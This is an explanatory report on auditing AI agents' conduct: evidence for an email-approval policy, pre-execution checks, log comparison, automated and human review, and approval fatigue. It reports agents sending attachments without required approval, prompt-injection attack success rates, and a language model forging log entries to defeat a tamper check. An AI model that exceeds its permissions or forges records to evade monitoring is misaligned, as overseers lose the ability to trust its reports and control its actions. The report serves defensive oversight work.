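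Existing drafts leave most of this work to the operator. The July text of AIMS, the IETF draft on agents' permissions, requires a written policy to be versioned and reviewable, but puts the policy's content and the criteria for compliance out of scope (Kasselman, 2026). Zhao points out that the draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A firm could therefore keep every required field and still be unable to check P-7.

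An audit of a claim about an agent's conduct can end in three ways. The claim is contradicted if the records show that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action in scope complied with the policy and there is evidence that the records include every action in scope. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### The email case in five states

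Zhao tests the March claim against five sets of evidence, labelled A to E. Zhao created the records as a teaching example and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but can't show how often real agents break such rules.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain | March claim undecidable |
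| B | For email tx-19, a grant, a log entry and a delivery that all match | This email complied |
| C | For tx-23, a click in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For tx-31, a log entry that names no grant, and no grant log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email undecidable |

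The configuration in State A shows what the agent could do, but finding out what it did requires records of its runs. An auditor might still want to report that the agent can email anyone, even though its task involves only one outside law firm.

In State B, three separately written records agree about tx-19. To support the March claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

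The finding in State C depends on the grant log being complete. In State D, the firm lost an hour of that log while moving its storage. The agent's entry for tx-31 also lacks the identifier that links the different records of one email. Reporting a violation here would be a mistake, because Alvarez's approval is absent from the surviving records but may have been in the missing hour. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate fault.

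Under this rule, a firm that loses the record of a violation gets a better verdict than a firm that keeps it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. A client could settle this in its contract, for example by treating a missing grant log as a breach in its own right.

In State E, the auditor still can't tell whether the fourth email came from the agent or from a person using the same account.

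### Why support needs more than contradiction

The claim covers every email, so one proven violation disproves it. Under Zhao's assumptions, the gateway's record and the agent's own entry establish that the agent sent tx-23, and a complete grant log would contain any grant that covered it. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out violations that nobody has seen. The agent's log alone can't rule them out, as the comparison of two histories with identical logs showed.

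Zhao proves a similar result about authorisation. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, no sound rule can return "supported".

The proof again uses two histories. A person approved the action in full in the first and nobody did in the second, but the agent's side kept the same records in both. The independent records also match, so a rule that uses all the records must give both histories the same verdict. A sound rule can't give the verdict "supported" in either history, because it would be wrong in the second.

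Even if a firm's employees carefully read each email before clicking in the chat window, the harness's record of the clicks can't prove that they read it. A grant that only permits the agent to "send email" is also insufficient, because it doesn't specify the recipient or the file. Zhao's model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder, which would be false if someone had stolen the session.

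### Narrow permissions, enforced before the action

An operator can prevent many violations by checking each tool call before it runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check whose rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. A rule can depend on the state of the system and on earlier events. For example, a shop's agent may exchange an item only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. Each confirmation works only once, and text that the agent reads never counts as one. The check blocks the call if any evidence is missing.

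Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service work for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents executed at least 33 calls that broke the rules without the check, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 70.9% with it when each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, a difference that could easily be chance. When refusals gave no reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

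A second test used deliberate attacks. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in material the agent read. But the agents had read-only permission in this test, so they also failed at most legitimate work that required a change. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Only the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, fairly showed the protection without that loss. Success on its harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

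The computer-checked proof shows that the check applies the Lean rules correctly, but not that the rules express the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules from the written policy and people corrected them, and they cover only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The guarantee also holds only if every consequential call passes through the check, and it doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a recorded confirmation. In the customer-service tests, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a wrong confirmation.

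An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. Attacks aimed at a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2% of protected customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unprotected ones. Similarly, a mail gateway that requires a grant could block tx-23, but it would deliver a summary with the wrong notice period if the recipient and file matched the grant.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) similarly concludes that checks of this kind help only if the system's state is enough to determine whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise allow the action, and the agent's work gives it opportunities to break the rule. Blocking a call can then even raise the success rate, because a forbidden change may otherwise go through without an error message and leave the task in the wrong state.

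### An independent record, compared in both directions

Enforcement provides no evidence about calls that bypass the check, so the auditor still needs a record that the harness doesn't write. For the March claim, the auditor checks that every delivery in the gateway's log has an entry in the agent's log, and that every email in the agent's log has a delivery in the gateway's log. The auditor then checks that each delivery has a grant.

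The best evidence that this works comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared the ledger with the log. In its fairest test, their method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. They also tried to defeat it by giving a language model the comparison rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asking it to add one false entry to each of 50 logs.

The model succeeded 35 times, each time by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. The copies passed because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained that text. Dai and colleagues then let each item in the ledger match only one item in the log. In a second round, the model was given information about this change and failed in all 50 attempts. Across the two rounds, all 65 attempts with newly written text also failed. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness that the original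 rule had passed.

An email audit can fail in the same way. If the agent sends one document to the same address twice and logs it once, an auditor who only looks for a matching entry will accept both deliveries. Zhao's advice to put a shared identifier on every email would prevent this, as long as the gateway records it too.

### Automatic checks of precise rules

Once the auditor has a reliable record, a program can test it against the policy. Nian and colleagues distinguish structural rules, which a machine can check using recorded fields, from semantic rules, which depend on meaning. P-7 and "This tool requires prior approval" are structural, while "Disclose nothing that could identify the customer" is semantic.

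Nian and colleagues prove that a structural rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from all the relevant entries, however many other events the log contains. An operator should therefore write its rules before designing its log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replays recorded attacks on agents, also concludes that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

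Automatic checks do well when the records are adequate. *VIGIL* (2026) translates the written instructions that come with an agent's add-on skills into rules, then checks a trace of the agent's actions against them. In its main test, it detected 69 of the 72 runs that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. A language model that judged the same runs with the full context missed 24 violations. Checking the runs against a list of permitted actions produced 47 false alarms, because the instructions rarely included every safe command or file.

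*VIGIL*'s errors arose outside the checking program. It missed violations when the relevant steps ran inside a script and left no trace, and it raised false alarms when the model that translated the instructions made a rule too broad or got the order of events wrong. An auditor should therefore ask who compared the coded rules with the policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. It recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people and running mutation tests, in which testers deliberately break a rule to see whether their test cases detect the error.

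Checks also work better when they examine results directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 tasks that agents had carried out on a computer. Hard-coded checks, which inspected the final state of the application, matched the human graders' verdicts on 113. A language model that read the agent's actions and screenshots matched them on 95, partly because an incorrect run could look right on the screen.

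An operator and an auditor can use the same checks. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a fixed set of checks made the same decision before and after the action on all 2,975 tool calls tested, in less than a millisecond per decision. The operator could block forbidden calls as they arise, and an auditor could later rerun the same checks on the record to confirm that none got through.

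### Review of rules that need judgement

A person or a model has to read what the agent wrote to check whether it followed a rule such as "don't mislead the client", because no program can apply that kind of rule by comparing fields. Both make many mistakes when they do this.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested a flight-booking agent against 20 rules. Code could check sixteen of them, but the other four needed judgement, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation. They trained a second model to pose as a customer and provoke violations. During this training, a language model helped to judge whether the agent had broken any of those four rules. They observed that rewards based on a model's verdicts invite over-optimisation, in which the trained model learns to produce the verdict that earns the reward instead of finding real violations. After a study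 with human reviewers, they rescored all their results with fixed rules.

Sankar and colleagues also used a model as a judge. They examined 88 of the runs it had flagged and found that some of its objections did not account for reliable evidence. In 18 cases, it flagged an agent for switching on roaming even though the phone company's data showed that the customer's line was abroad.

A model can do better on a narrower question. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a second model decides whether to block each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For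 example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. An auditor who accepted Alvarez's click as approval for tx-23 would make a similar mistake.

People did far worse in a later test. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, but neither fact easily explains so large a gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

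Reviewers may also not realize how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail. They often missed faults with no such signal, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks, and others misread evidence of the fault.

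A record that a reviewer opened a file and spent ten minutes on it is weak evidence of a good review. An operator can learn more by planting known violations among the reviewer's cases, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### 100 violations in a million actions

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 break a rule, and a reviewer catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. The reviewer flags 90 violations and 9,999 permitted actions, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flags is correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need about 336 hours to check them all, and would not see the ten violations the reviewer missed.

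| Reviewer | Real violations flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Has the error rates of Anthropic's early version | 83 | About 4,000 | 2% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, and a second such reviewer checks every flag | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

A second reviewer helps a great deal in the last row, but only because the calculation assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of one model probably make some of the same mistakes. Both stages of Anthropic's early version used the same model and the same information. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17%.

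Reading a random sample avoids the large number of flags but finds few rare violations. An auditor who reads 3,000 of the million actions has about a 74% chance of seeing no violation at all. A rule like P-7 largely avoids the problem, because a program can compare every delivery with the grants and flag only those that don't match. Most of its flags should be real violations or faults in the records, and the firm needs to know about both. A vague rule is therefore worth rewriting as a precise one wherever the precise version still covers what matters.

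### Is this too costly, and does approval make people careless?

Nian and colleagues argue that operators can reduce the overhead and privacy intrusion of recording and checking by recording selectively, removing private details and keeping hashes instead of full contents. Their own system, which checks calls before they run, adds only milliseconds to each call, so the computing time looks minor. In a small test, it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

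Review is the larger expense. *ToolGuardian* notes that a model that reviews every action uses paid computation each time, while a coded rule costs almost nothing to run once it is written. Human review costs more than model review, which is another reason to reserve it for questions that rules can't settle.

A more serious objection is that constant requests for approval make people careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval wasn't informative enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

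Asking more often can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and in that model a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people, although the decline among Anthropic's testers fits it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. The same report describes Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

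In reply, Zhao proposes asking for approval less often but more precisely. Alvarez could approve one grant that lists six documents for the client's outside lawyers, instead of clicking six times in the chat window. An auditor can still check each email, because its recipient and attachment must match the grant.

Data from Claude Code give this idea some support. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently give plans more thought. But a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the figures don't show that people would spot a dangerous document in a batch. Carelessly approving a batch can also do more damage than carelessly approving a single action. The firm could limit the damage by restricting each grant to one recipient and a short list of files, and by making it expire quickly.

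### What an operator could truthfully publish

An operator with modest evidence can still make a true and useful statement, as long as they don't claim more than the evidence supports. The table gives suggested wording for seven kinds of evidence, using invented dates and numbers.

| Evidence | Wording the operator could publish | Wording that would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own log | "We designed our agent's software to log each email that it sends." | "Every email is in the log." |
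| A hash chain, with a checkpoint held by an outside auditor | "The entries covered by the hash that our auditor received on 1 April have not changed since then." | "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." |
| Attestation of the harness | "Hardware attestation on 1 March showed that the server had loaded version 2.4 of our published software." | "Our software recorded everything correctly." |
| A gateway log compared with the agent's log in both directions | "For March, we matched all 240 emails with attachments that the mail gateway delivered from the agent's account to entries in the agent's log, and found no extra entries." | "The agent did nothing that we did not record." |
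| A matching grant for each of those emails | "Before each of these 240 emails went out, a signed-in user had approved its recipient and attachment." | "Our staff read and understood every email." |
| Enforcement at the gateway | "Since 1 April, we have set the gateway to refuse attachments without a matching grant. It refused all 200 that we tried in a test." | "Our agent cannot leak documents." |
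| Review by a person or a model | "A reviewer read 500 of March's 9,000 summaries, chosen at random, and reported four errors. The same reviewer found 41 of 50 errors that we had planted." | "Our agent's summaries are accurate." |

The statement about grants supports the full March claim only if the firm can also show that all its external email must pass through the gateway and that the gateway's log is complete. The operator should always publish the policy's version and name who wrote each record. Nian and colleagues propose a short "Auditability Card" for this purpose. It describes which actions and stages an agent system records, which rules a machine can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the records, and what happens if logs go missing.

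Zhao's firm could not publish the statement about grants for March. It could truthfully say that the agent sent at least one attachment, in tx-23, without the approval P-7 requires. It would have to add that it can't tell whether tx-31 had approval, because it lost an hour of the grant log, and that it doesn't know who sent an email missing from the agent's log.
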